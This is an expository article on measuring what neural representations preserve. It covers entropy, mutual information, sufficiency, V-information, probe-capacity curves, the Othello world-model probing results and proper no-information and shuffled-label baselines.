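# Measuring how much structure a representation preserves: sufficiency curves over capacity and no-information baselines

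## Representations, probes and what it means to preserve information

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers that a fixed map outputs for an input such as a sentence or an image. A neural network computes at least one such list per layer, and much of the research on how networks work consists of finding out what those lists preserve about the input. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a separate predictor trained to recover a chosen property of the input, called the target, from the representation alone while the network stays frozen. If the probe does well, the researcher concludes that the representation preserves the property.

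Researchers often report one score for one probe. A fuller measurement uses a series of probes, from very restricted to very flexible, or a series of summaries, from coarse to fine, and plots how much of the target each one recovers. It measures every result against the best score that a predictor could reach with no access to the input. The curve then shows whether a restricted probe can recover a property from the representation or only a flexible one can.

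In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ran the GUM treebank through Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The treebank contains about 14,000 English sentences in which every word has one of 17 part-of-speech tags, such as noun, verb or determiner. At layer 30, close to the model's output, each word is represented by a vector of 4,096 numbers, and a probe trained on these vectors predicted the correct tag 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached 88% on vectors from the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each word but not yet added any information from its neighbours.

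X denotes the input, Z the representation (here, the vector) and Y the target (here, the tag). Llama processes text from left to right, so X is the text up to and including the word. If the model splits the word into pieces, X ends at the first piece, because Bondielli and colleagues used that piece. A difference of four percentage points in accuracy does not settle whether layer 30 preserves more about the tag than the embedding layer does, or how much more.

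### Entropy, log loss and mutual information

Unlike accuracy, log loss depends on how confident a predictor was. The predictor assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true answer, averaged over many cases. Log loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2.

Suppose a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten. A forecaster who announces 90% heads before every toss pays 0.15 bits when heads comes up and 3.32 bits when tails does, which averages out at 0.47. A forecaster who treats the coin as fair pays exactly 1 bit every time. Overconfidence costs something too: announcing 99% heads brings the average to 0.68 bits. Without some clue about the individual tosses nobody can do better than 0.47 on average, and this floor is the coin's entropy:

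H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0.

Now let the coin be fair, and let a friend who glimpses each toss report the outcome correctly nine times in ten. Anyone who hears the report faces the same odds as with the bent coin, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. That remainder is the conditional entropy H(Y|Z), with the report as Z. The report has removed the other 0.53 bits, and the amount removed is the mutual information between report and coin:

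I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that probing does, or should, estimate this quantity. For English words with 16 possible tags, they put the entropy of the tag at 3.61 bits, a little under the 4 bits that 16 equally common tags would have. They then trained 50 probes on the vectors of BERT, an older language model from Google, and kept the one that did best on validation data. Its log loss on fresh text was 0.23 bits, so the vectors carry at least about 3.38 bits about the tag.

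The "or more" comes from a short piece of algebra. A probe's expected log loss splits into two parts:

log loss of the probe = H(Y|Z) + D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the tags given the vector and the probabilities that the probe assigns. The overconfident forecaster's 0.68 bits split the same way, into 0.47 bits that no forecaster could avoid and 0.21 bits from bad forecasting. Because D is never negative, a poor probe can only understate what the representation holds, sampling error aside. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the best probe available, however complex, contrary to the common preference for simple probes.

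### Processing cannot add information

Let the friend whisper each report to a second friend, who mishears one in ten. The second friend ends up right 82% of the time, and the 0.53 bits have shrunk to 0.32. Nothing that the second friend does with the whispers can bring the figure back above 0.53. The general rule is the data processing inequality. If a process computes Z from X, with at most some extra randomness that has nothing to do with Y, then

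I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

A layer of a network is a function of the network's input, so it never holds more Shannon information about any target than the raw input does, however many parameters went into computing it. The later layers put what was in the text into a form that is easier to use, but mutual information does not measure how easy information is to use.

Pimentel and colleagues took the point further by assuming that no two words in any two sentences ever receive exactly the same vector. The assumption is mild if one ignores rounding, because there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors. The map from text to vectors is then reversible in principle, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and we know how much the layer preserves before training a probe. The embedding layer can still preserve less, because it gives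 *love* the same vector whether the word is a noun or a verb. Any two later layers that meet the assumption preserve the same amount of information.

The same study shows that trained probes do not behave this way. In Basque, the best probe on BERT's vectors left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the tag, while the best probe on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, left only 0.29. In theory, BERT's vectors hold at least as much information about the tag as the word's identity does. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the reversal to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set, in this case about 73,000 words. The amount of information a trained probe extracts therefore differs from the amount the representation holds, and the gap varies between representations. They called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" and said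 they did not have one.

### Sufficiency, and sufficiency for a purpose

Ronald Fisher introduced sufficiency around 1920 to describe a summary that keeps all the information in a sample about an unknown parameter. Similarly, a representation Z of X is sufficient for Y when X adds no information about Y beyond what Z provides. *Studying the Interplay between Information Loss and Operation Loss in Representations* (Silva, Tobar and colleagues, 2024) writes this condition as I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), which implies that X and Y are independent given Z. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (2026) states it more concretely, as the ability to compute the full distribution of Y given X from Z alone.

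That is often more than the task requires. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) ties sufficiency to a loss function, the rule that scores predictions. A representation is Bayes-sufficient for a given loss if some predictor that uses only the representation can make the best possible decisions under that loss. The paper gives an example with two inputs, for which the probability that Y = 1 is 0.55 and 0.95. If the loss only counts errors, the best prediction is Y = 1 for both inputs, so a representation can merge them without raising the error rate. Under log loss it must keep them separate, because the predictor has to report the probabilities. If the two inputs are equally common, merging them leaves the lowest achievable error rate at 25% but raises the lowest achievable log loss from 0.64 to 0.81 bits.

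The loss determines what a representation must keep about the probabilities of Y given the input. If the loss counts errors, the representation need only keep the most probable class. Squared loss requires the average value of Y given the input, and log loss requires the probability of every class. Log loss is the strictest of the three, and sufficiency under it is the same as ordinary statistical sufficiency.

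*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) quantifies this with a toy task. The input is a random digit from 0 to 7 and 16 fair coin flips, 19 bits in all. The label depends only on the digit. It is 1 if the digit is 4 or more and 0 otherwise, but noise flips it 20% of the time for even digits and 10% of the time for odd ones. To minimise errors, a predictor needs only 1 bit, which is whether the digit is 4 or more. Under log loss it needs a second bit, whether the digit is even, because the probability it should assign to each label depends on the noise rate. The losses in the table follow from the definition of the task.

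| What the representation keeps | Size | Lowest error rate | Lowest log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole input | 19 bits | 15% | 0.595 bits |
| Half of the range, and even or odd | 2 bits | 15% | 0.595 bits |
| Half of the range only | 1 bit | 15% | 0.610 bits |
| The 16 coin flips only | 16 bits | 50% | 1.000 bit |

Sufficiency is a yes-or-no property, so it does not distinguish a small loss of information from a total one. In the table, a representation that keeps only the half of the range and one that keeps only the coin flips are both insufficient under log loss, even though the first loses just 0.014 of the input's 0.405 bits about the label and the second loses all of them. The problem is worse on real data, because no finite sample can certify an exact equality and almost any summary that drops something will narrowly fail to be sufficient.

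When a representation Z is not sufficient, we can report how far it falls short. Nikolaou calls this shortfall deficiency and defines it as the lowest loss that any predictor can reach from Z, minus the lowest loss that any predictor can reach from X. Under log loss it equals I(X;Y|Z), the information about Y that X adds once Z is known. Silva and colleagues call this gap "information loss" and compare it with "operation loss", the rise in the lowest achievable error rate. They prove that if the information loss of a sequence of representations shrinks to zero, the operation loss does too, and that a strictly weaker condition also guarantees this. Full sufficiency is therefore stricter than necessary for anyone who only wants to classify. In Nikolaou's task, the half of the range has zero operation loss but a small positive information loss.

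### Two kinds of capacity

A graded deficiency alone does not help with the language model, because its definition allows any predictor, including one that reconstructs the text from the vector and then tags the word from scratch. The deficiency is therefore zero at every layer where the map from text to vectors is reversible. To tell these layers apart, we have to limit the predictor in some way.

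A researcher can limit either the probe or the representation. To limit the probe, they may allow only linear classifiers, then small neural networks, then larger ones, and record how much of the target each family recovers from the same vectors. V-information is the amount that a given family recovers beyond the no-information baseline. To limit the representation, they can use an abstraction, which is a map that merges inputs, states or variables into fewer ones, and measure how much information about the target survives at each size. For example, recording only which half of the range a digit falls in merges eight digits into two groups. In the information bottleneck, the goal is to keep as much information about the target as a summary of limited size can hold. Writers use "capacity" for both the power of the probe and the size of the abstraction, so it helps to distinguish the two.

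The data processing inequality applies differently to curves over probe capacity and curves over abstraction coarseness. Enlarging the probe leaves the representation and its Shannon information unchanged, so the curve records how much of that information each probe family extracts. Coarsening the abstraction can reduce the information itself, since each merger may destroy some of it permanently. If a curve is already high at low capacity, then for probes the target is represented in a form that simple predictors can use, whereas for abstractions the target depends on little of the input's detail.

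Probes are hard to order by power. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the number of layers is not an adequate measure, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent practically any function if the layer is wide enough. A low score at one capacity also does not prove that the information is absent. Sevetlidis notes that the probe may instead have had too little capacity or too little data, or that training may not have found the solution.

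The whole measurement has no established name. "Capacity-indexed sufficiency curve" describes it fairly well, but published work does not seem to use the term. The parts have separate names: loss-capacity curves, Pareto probing, minimum description length probing, V-information (also called usable information) and information bottleneck curves. Some of these developed close together, and *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) cites the papers on Pareto probing, description length and usable information together.

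In *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, Mohr and van Rijn (2022) use the name "capacity curve" for a plot that Cortes and colleagues had left unnamed. It shows a learner's performance against its complexity, with the amount of data held fixed. Given enough data and a flexible enough learner, the error falls towards the intrinsic noise of the data, which no learner can get below. Cortes and colleagues were studying learners and datasets, and their learners took raw data as input. A sufficiency curve over probes uses a frozen representation as the input instead, and measures the gain over what a predictor could achieve with no input.

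## Why one probe score at one capacity misleads

A probe's score depends on both the representation and the probe, and a single score cannot separate their effects. This can mislead researchers in three ways. A probe that is too weak may miss information that a slightly stronger one would find, so they conclude that the representation lacks it. A probe that is strong enough may compute the target itself, so they credit the network with a computation that happened in the probe. And when they compare two representations, the ranking they get from a weak probe may reverse with a stronger one.

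Rankings can reverse because each representation has its own curve. Write L(V, Z) for the lowest loss that any probe in a family V can reach from a representation Z, and let V′ be a larger family that includes every probe in V. Then, for every representation,

L(V′, Z) ≤ L(V, Z)

because the larger family still contains the smaller one's best probe. But the loss may drop a lot for one representation and hardly at all for another, so the one that was behind can overtake.

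### The Othello network

Researchers have encountered all three problems in a network trained on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves requires replaying the game.

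In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, such as C5 or F4, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict the next one. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02% when they left out every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

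Li and colleagues then tested whether the network keeps track of the board. After each layer, the network holds a vector of 512 numbers for the latest move. They trained probes to predict from this vector whether a given square was black, white or empty. The linear probe computes one weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each of the three answers and picks the answer with the largest sum. The two-layer probe computes a set of intermediate sums, replaces the negative ones with zero and takes weighted sums of the results, so it can combine facts in ways that a single weighted sum cannot. They trained both probes on vectors from the trained network and from one with random weights. The table gives the probes' error rates.

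| Layer | Linear probe, trained network | Two-layer probe, trained network | Linear probe, random weights | Two-layer probe, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9% | 11.3% | 26.7% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 7.5% | 27.1% | 25.4% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 | 20.6% | 3.4% | 28.0% | 25.8% |
| 5 | 21.1% | 2.4% | 28.3% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 21.6% | 1.8% | 28.5% | 26.2% |
| 7 | 22.2% | 1.7% | 28.7% | 26.2% |
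| 8 | 23.1% | 4.6% | 28.9% | 26.4% |

For comparison, a probe that always answers "empty" is wrong about 53% of the time. (A footnote in the paper gives 47%, but about 30 of the 64 squares are empty on average, so 47% is presumably the share that such a probe gets right.)

With the linear probe, the trained network's best layer has an error rate of 20.4%, only slightly better than the 26.7% for the random network's best layer. A researcher who used only this probe could reasonably have concluded that the trained network does not represent the board. With the two-layer probe, the trained network's error rate falls to 1.7%.

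Which layer represents the board best also depends on the probe. Layer 3 beats layer 7 by 1.8 percentage points under the linear probe but trails it by 3.1 under the two-layer probe. Layer 1 also beats layers 7 and 8 under the linear probe, although the two-layer probe makes several times as many errors at layer 1 as at layer 7.

The two-layer probe may still have worked out the board itself, an objection that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises against the study. The random network provides good evidence against this. On that network, the two-layer probe beats the linear one by less than three points at every layer, so it evidently cannot reconstruct the board from just any trace of the moves. The evidence is not conclusive, because training may have given the network a clearer record of who played where, from which the probe could work out the board.

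Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the information that the two-layer probe decodes. They adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, and then checked which moves the network predicted. The predictions changed to match the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors relative to its legal moves, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The edit worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

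An appendix to the study varies the number of hidden units in the two-layer probe and finds that accuracy rises with it. These results form a capacity curve, but the main text reports only one size of two-layer probe.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a linear representation in the same network by changing the labels. Its probe predicted whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was 99.6% accurate at the best layer, compared with 75.0% with the old labels.

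A black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is. Suppose the network's vectors contain one direction for mine or yours and another for whose turn it is. A probe has to combine the two to recover the colour, and no weighted sum can do this, because the same "mine" signal means black on one turn and white on the next. A two-layer probe can do it easily. So the suspicion about the two-layer probe was partly right. The probe did compute something itself, but it only converted "mine" into a colour, which takes far less computation than replaying the game.

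With the old labels, Nanda and colleagues' linear probe was right 75.0% of the time. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 73% of the time, so the linear probe may have recovered almost nothing about colour.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) repeated the comparison with fresh probes on the released network. The table shows error rates at the best or selected layer in all three studies.

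| Study | Linear, black/white | Nonlinear, black/white | Linear, mine/yours | Nonlinear, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 20.4% | 1.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Nanda and colleagues | 25.0% | 1.3% | 0.4% | not tested |
| Garg | 25.5% | 10.8% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

When the squares are labeled black and white, the error falls steeply from the linear to the nonlinear probe. When the same vectors from the same network are labeled mine and yours, the linear probe's error is already close to zero, and extra capacity gains nothing. Garg's nonlinear probe does much worse on black and white than the earlier nonlinear probes did, probably because it had only about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than in the original work. The shortage affected the linear probe for mine and yours far less.

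Garg also built a predictor that doesn't use the network. For each square, it receives a few facts from the list of moves, such as whether anyone has played there, which player did and how long ago, but nothing about discs changing colour afterwards. When the possible answers are black, white and empty, this predictor is correct on 80% of all squares, but only 64% of those that hold a disc. The linear probe is correct on only 74% of all squares, less than the predictor, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks the game at all. The nonlinear probe for black and white closes 45% of the gap between the predictor and a perfect score, and the linear probe for mine and yours closes 92% of the corresponding gap. As Garg acknowledges, a predictor with some rule of thumb for colour changes would score higher, and the probes would then close a smaller share of the gap.

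The linear result is a much better answer to the objection that the probe computed the board, because a single weighted sum cannot replay a game. Nanda and colleagues also repeated the editing experiment by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. This left 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the more elaborate method of Li and colleagues. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the linear probe works even on a single-layer Othello network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiments to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method. Because that method uses no labels, its accuracy cannot be explained by a probe learning the task from labelled boards.

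It is less clear how far the network relies on the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. This counts against the two-step procedure that *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises as the accepted view, in which the network first updates its linear model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Vafa and colleagues found a further problem in a version trained on real championship games. After two openings that lead to the same board, it may predict a move in one case and reject it in the other. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) cite this result in *From States to Dynamics* and infer that a network can pass board probes almost perfectly while relying on memorised patterns. The championship version is a weak example of passing "almost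 perfectly", though, because in the original study its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time and the two-layer probe was wrong on at least 9.4% of squares.

Nanda and colleagues concluded more generally that a description that seems natural to a person, such as black and white, may not be natural for a network. They imagined a network that computes gravity and contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Researchers will call the representation linear if they probe for squared distance but nonlinear if they probe for distance. Plotting the whole curve does not remove this problem, because the capacity at which the curve rises depends on how the researcher expresses the target.

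### Simple probes or strong ones

Researchers who study language models were arguing about which probe to use well before the Othello work. A probe that contains an Othello simulator will get every square right from the list of moves alone, with no network involved. That perfect score leaves open whether the list of moves represents the board.

Those who prefer simple probes would say that a powerful probe's high score reflects what the probe did rather than structure in the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe has found linguistic structure in the representation or has just learned the task. They recommended probes that do well on the real task and badly on a control task with random labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) also advises researchers to use a control of this kind and not to select probes on log loss alone.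 Nanda and colleagues share the worry about powerful probes, and add that linear probes are easier to interpret because each feature corresponds to a direction.

Pimentel and colleagues reply that the question poses a false dichotomy. If probing means estimating mutual information, then learning the task from a representation is the same as showing that the representation encodes the structure, and the best probe is the one that gives the tightest estimate. By this standard, the list of moves completely represents the board.

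They accept that, by the same standard, BERT's vectors cannot beat the raw sentence, and the comparison with simpler vectors runs into a similar difficulty. Write X for the sentence, W for the word on its own and Y for its tag. With perfect probes, the advantage of BERT's vectors over the word's identity would be

I(Y;X) − I(Y;W) = I(Y;X|W)

This is the information that the rest of the sentence adds about the tag once the word is known. The formula doesn't depend on BERT, so any other network that gives every word in every sentence its own vector would get the same figure. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we can learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

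The two sides also disagree about an experiment on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. A linear probe predicts parts of speech better from ELMo's second layer than from its lowest layer, which represents each word without context. With a probe that has one hidden layer, the advantage disappears. Hewitt and Liang took this as a reason to prefer the simpler probe, since the stronger one had hidden a real difference. Pimentel and colleagues instead favored a still stronger probe. They thought the linear result showed only that the information is perhaps more accessible in the second layer.

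These readings are compatible if we treat the two probe scores as points on one curve. The linear probe gets more from the second layer, but this advantage disappears with the stronger probe, which can do more of the processing itself. A reader needs both scores to know what the second layer has contributed, although each side would report only one and treat the other as misleading.

The points on the curve therefore measure different things. The low end shows whether the information is in a form that a simple probe can use. This matters because the next part of the network also processes the vector in a fairly simple way, beginning by multiplying it by a matrix. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this may be why linear representations emerge. If the score here is low, the information may still be present in another form, as it was with black and white discs.

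At the high end of capacity, a probe's score measures how much information the representation contains in any form. For Othello, we know this score without training a probe. The moves determine the board, so as long as no two games produce the same vector, a perfect probe makes no errors at any layer, even in a network with random weights. The score therefore can't distinguish layer 3 from layer 7, a trained network from an untrained one, or either network from the list of moves. It is the right measure for testing whether information has been lost, for instance whether someone with unlimited resources could recover a private detail from a stored vector.

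The most informative comparison in the original Othello study uses a probe of intermediate capacity. At layer 7, a two-layer probe has an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on the random one. This probe is stronger than people who favor simple probes would like, but much weaker than the best probe one could train. It separates the two networks because it can convert "mine" into "black" but cannot replay a game from whatever the random network retains.

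Researchers have trouble reaching either end of the curve. Probes can be more restricted than the linear probe, which is the conventional starting point. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a linear probe for the whole Othello board that has 98,304 parameters and 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. The paper's own probe learns a short vector for each square and another for each state, and combines them to make its predictions. It reaches 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters. So the curve extends below the linear probe's capacity, and the accuracy there shows that the directions for different squares share structure.

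Pimentel and colleagues' best probe extracted no more information about parts of speech from BERT than from fastText in six of the eleven languages they studied, including Basque. For the grammatical relation between two words, their best probe extracted more from BERT in all eleven. Even their best probes therefore fell short of the theoretical limit in at least some languages, and a score from the strongest available probe still depends on the probe and on the amount of training data.

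## The baseline that sees no input

A probe with a log loss of 0.40 bits may have recovered a lot from a representation or almost nothing, depending on how predictable the target is without it. If the target is as unpredictable as a fair coin, the best prediction made without the representation has a log loss of 1 bit, so the probe gains 0.60 bits. If the target is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, that baseline loss is only 0.47 bits and the gain is 0.07. A sufficiency curve plots this gain, so its zero point depends on how prediction without the input is defined.

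### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this gain into a measure of information. They start from a predictive family V, the set of predictors that an observer may use. Each predictor f takes a representation and returns a probability for every possible answer. It also returns probabilities for the null input, written ∅, which carries no information about the target. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss in the family when the predictors see the representation:

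H_V(Y|Z) = inf E[−log₂ f[Z](Y)], over all f in V

Here "inf" means the lowest value, or the value that the losses approach if no single predictor attains it. The same expression with ∅ in place of Z gives the no-information baseline, H_V(Y|∅). V-information is the difference:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z)

When V contains every possible predictor, this quantity is the mutual information. With a smaller family, it gives the kind of definition of "ease of extraction" that Pimentel and colleagues wanted, although its value depends on the family chosen.

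In a simplified version of the Othello network, the vector for a disc holds only two numbers. The first is 1 if the disc is mine and 0 if it is yours. The second is 1 if black is about to move and 0 if white is. All four combinations are equally common. Together the numbers determine the disc's colour, so the vector holds 1 bit of Shannon information about it. A linear probe can do no better than predicting 50/50 every time, so the V-information for the linear family is 0. If the probe can also use the product of the two numbers, its loss can get as close to zero as we like, so the V-information is 1 bit.

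V-information is an average over cases, and its value for a single case can be negative. When the friend who is right nine times in ten reports a fair coin correctly, the forecaster gains 0.85 bits compared with ignoring the friend. When the report is wrong, the forecaster loses 2.32 bits. Averaged over all reports, the gain is the 0.53 bits of mutual information.

The average can't be negative if the family satisfies a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. For any probabilities that a predictor in the family can output, the family must also contain a predictor that outputs those same probabilities for every input, including the null input. The family therefore contains a predictor that makes the best blind forecast even when it receives the representation. Its loss equals the baseline, so the best loss with the representation is no higher.

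Most probes meet the condition, because setting all the input weights to zero leaves a constant forecast set by the constant term. A linear probe without a constant term does not meet it. Suppose the labels split 90/10 and the inputs are useless and symmetric around zero. The probe can output 90% for some inputs but not for all of them, and its best option is to output 50% for every input, which gives a loss of 1 bit. A forecaster that sees no input has a loss of 0.47 bits, so the measured gain over that baseline is −0.53 bits.

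### R-squared as a special case

Anyone who reports R², the share of a numerical target's variance that a regression explains, is already using a no-information baseline. Let each predictor output a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the representation and whose variance is fixed at ½. Its log loss, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), is the squared error plus a constant. The best blind forecast centres the distribution on the target's average, so its expected squared error is the variance of Y. The constants cancel:

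I_V(Z→Y) = Var(Y) − (mean squared error) = R² · Var(Y)

The scale of V-information depends on the target's units. A target in centimetres has 10,000 times the variance that it has in metres, so the same regression yields 10,000 times as much V-information, while R² stays the same. If the variance of the forecasts is also fitted and the family is otherwise the same, V-information no longer depends on the units and equals −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits, so an R² of 0.75 corresponds to 1 bit.

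### Computation can create usable information

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference from Shannon information with RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. Given unlimited computing power, anyone could work out the original message from the encrypted one. The two versions therefore carry the same Shannon information about any label, such as the message's topic. But an ordinary text classifier can do almost nothing with the encrypted version. If t is the decryption algorithm and V is a family of text classifiers,

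I_V(t(Z)→Y) > I_V(Z→Y) ≈ 0

The data processing inequality implies that processing the input cannot increase its mutual information with the label. Decrypting the input can still increase V-information, because no classifier in V could do the decryption itself. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) describes such processing as making existing information more usable without creating new information.

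A later layer of a network can therefore have more V-information about a target than an earlier one, as the Othello probes suggested when their error fell from layer 1 to layer 7. V-information also depends on direction. Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, so the input has plenty of usable information about the output, while the output has very little about the input.

Xu and colleagues tried to recover the order of frames in short videos of two moving digits. In one version the digits moved deterministically, so every pair of frames had the same Shannon mutual information, and it couldn't be used to identify neighbouring frames. They used the image-prediction network PixelCNN++ as the predictive family, and V-information still allowed them to order frames fewer than nine steps apart. V-information varied more irregularly with distance than in videos with random motion,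 and they attributed this to overfitting.

### Choosing the baseline

The null input does not determine which constant forecast to compare with, and researchers use several. The table shows the loss for each when 90% of the labels are of one kind and 10% are of the other.

| Forecast without input | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for each label | 50% | 1.000 bit |
| 100% for the majority label | 90% | infinite |
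| 99% for the majority label | 90% | 0.677 bits |
| 90% for the majority label, matching the label frequencies | 90% | 0.469 bits |

If the score is accuracy, the baseline should be the majority guess. When 90% of cases have the majority label, a probe that is right 90% of the time has gained nothing over that baseline. But it may still have recovered information that doesn't raise accuracy. Suppose the representation sorts the cases into two equal halves, and the majority label has a probability of 98% in one half and 82% in the other. The best guess is the majority label in both halves, so accuracy stays at 90%, but the log loss falls by 0.06 bits, to 0.411.

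Under log loss, the right baseline is to predict the label frequencies. Any other constant forecast has an expected loss equal to the entropy plus a penalty for getting the frequencies wrong. Using a uniform guess as the baseline therefore overstates every probe's gain. With 90/10 labels, a probe that has learned only the frequencies appears to gain 0.53 bits. For the English part-of-speech tags in Pimentel and colleagues' study, the overstatement would be smaller, at 4 − 3.61 = 0.39 bits.

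A majority guess made with certainty cannot serve as a log-loss baseline, because its loss becomes infinite the first time it is wrong. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, similarly warns that if the family contains only a predictor that is certain and sometimes wrong, its loss can be infinite, which makes the subtraction that defines V-information meaningless.

If the target is a label, a researcher can get the baseline by counting label frequencies in the training data, but if the target is a piece of text, they need to train a blind predictor. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, measured how much product listings on the marketplace Etsy reveal about whether an AI agent would select the product. They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on the listings and another on a null input, and compared the two on listings that neither had seen. They note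 that training a large model isn't guaranteed to find the best predictor in its family. The measured gain from seeing the listing is too low if the model that sees it falls short of that best predictor, and too high if the blind model falls short.

### Keeping the baseline the same along the curve

V-information can fall when the family grows. It is the entropy without the input, which is the baseline, minus the entropy with the input. Xu and colleagues prove only that neither entropy rises as the family grows, so V-information falls if the baseline drops by more than the entropy with the input.

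Suppose a forecaster may announce only a 99% or a 1% chance of heads, and a truthful friend tells them how the bent coin has landed. Without the friend, their best option is always to say 99%, which gives an average loss of 0.677 bits. With the friend, their loss is 0.014 bits, so the V-information is 0.663 bits. If the forecaster may instead announce any probability, their average loss is 0.469 bits without the friend and 0 with the friend, so the V-information is 0.469 bits. Enlarging the family of allowed forecasts has therefore reduced the V-information. The smaller family's V-information also exceeded the coin's entropy, which is the total uncertainty about how the coin landed.

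Both oddities disappear if every family on the curve contains every constant forecast. The baseline is then the entropy of the target, H(Y), at every capacity. The gain never falls as the family grows, and it never exceeds the mutual information. Ordinary classification probes meet this condition if they have a freely adjustable constant term for each answer. If a researcher varies capacity by penalising large weights, the penalty should exclude those constant terms.

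### Gains from useless inputs

All of this concerns the best predictor for the whole population. A probe trained on a finite sample can reduce its training loss by fitting noise, and with more capacity it can fit more noise.

For a linear regression on k inputs that have nothing to do with the target, the R² on N training examples averages about k/N. By the formula −½ ln(1 − R²), the apparent gain is then about

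k/(2N) nats

as long as k is much smaller than N. A standard result in statistics, Wilks's theorem, gives the same figure for a linear probe with two classes. With 768 inputs, a common width for a network's vectors, and 5,000 examples, this comes to 0.077 nats, or 0.11 bits. If the labels split 90/10, the probe appears to have recovered almost a quarter of the target's entropy from inputs that contain nothing. With more classes the figure grows, because the probe has a further set of weights for each one.

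With less data, the approximation breaks down and the problem gets worse. Given 1,400 examples with 768 random inputs each, a linear probe can almost certainly separate coin-flip labels without error. Its gain on the training data is then the full 1 bit.

The remedy is to measure the loss on examples the probe has not seen. The noise it fitted doesn't recur there, so without regularisation the useless inputs raise its loss about 0.11 bits above the baseline's. A true gain of zero therefore appears as roughly +0.11 bits on the training data and −0.11 on new data. Penalising large weights or stopping training early brings both figures closer to zero.

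Estimates of the gain fluctuate even on held-out data. Zhang and colleagues note that theirs can land slightly above or below zero when the true V-information is zero, so they treat any estimate below 0.01 bits as zero. They applied this rule to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or neither. A language model that saw only the words shared by both sentences gained 0.289 bits, compared with 0.969 from the full pairs. That is far above the threshold, so word overlap alone partly predicts the labels. For smaller effects, a threshold of 0.01 bits can be too strict or too lenient, depending on the test set. If gains on single examples have a standard deviation of 1 bit, the standard error with 1,000 test examples is about 0.03 bits, three times the threshold.

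A shuffled-pairing null provides a baseline specific to the experimental setup. The researcher keeps the same vectors and labels but randomly reassigns which label goes with which vector. They then train and test the probe exactly as before, including any search over settings, and repeat this for multiple shuffles. The label frequencies, the number of inputs and the number of examples stay the same, but the vectors now contain no information about the labels. The results show how much gain the procedure produces without that information.

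The researcher has to run the shuffled baseline separately at each capacity, because a larger probe fits more noise. The shuffled curve is more useful as a reference than as a correction to subtract from the real curve. At high capacity its held-out gain may be well below zero, so subtracting it would overstate the real probe's gain. If the real probe's gain is clearly above the shuffled probes' but still below zero, the representation probably contains some information about the target, but this probe can't use it to achieve a positive held-out gain with this much data.

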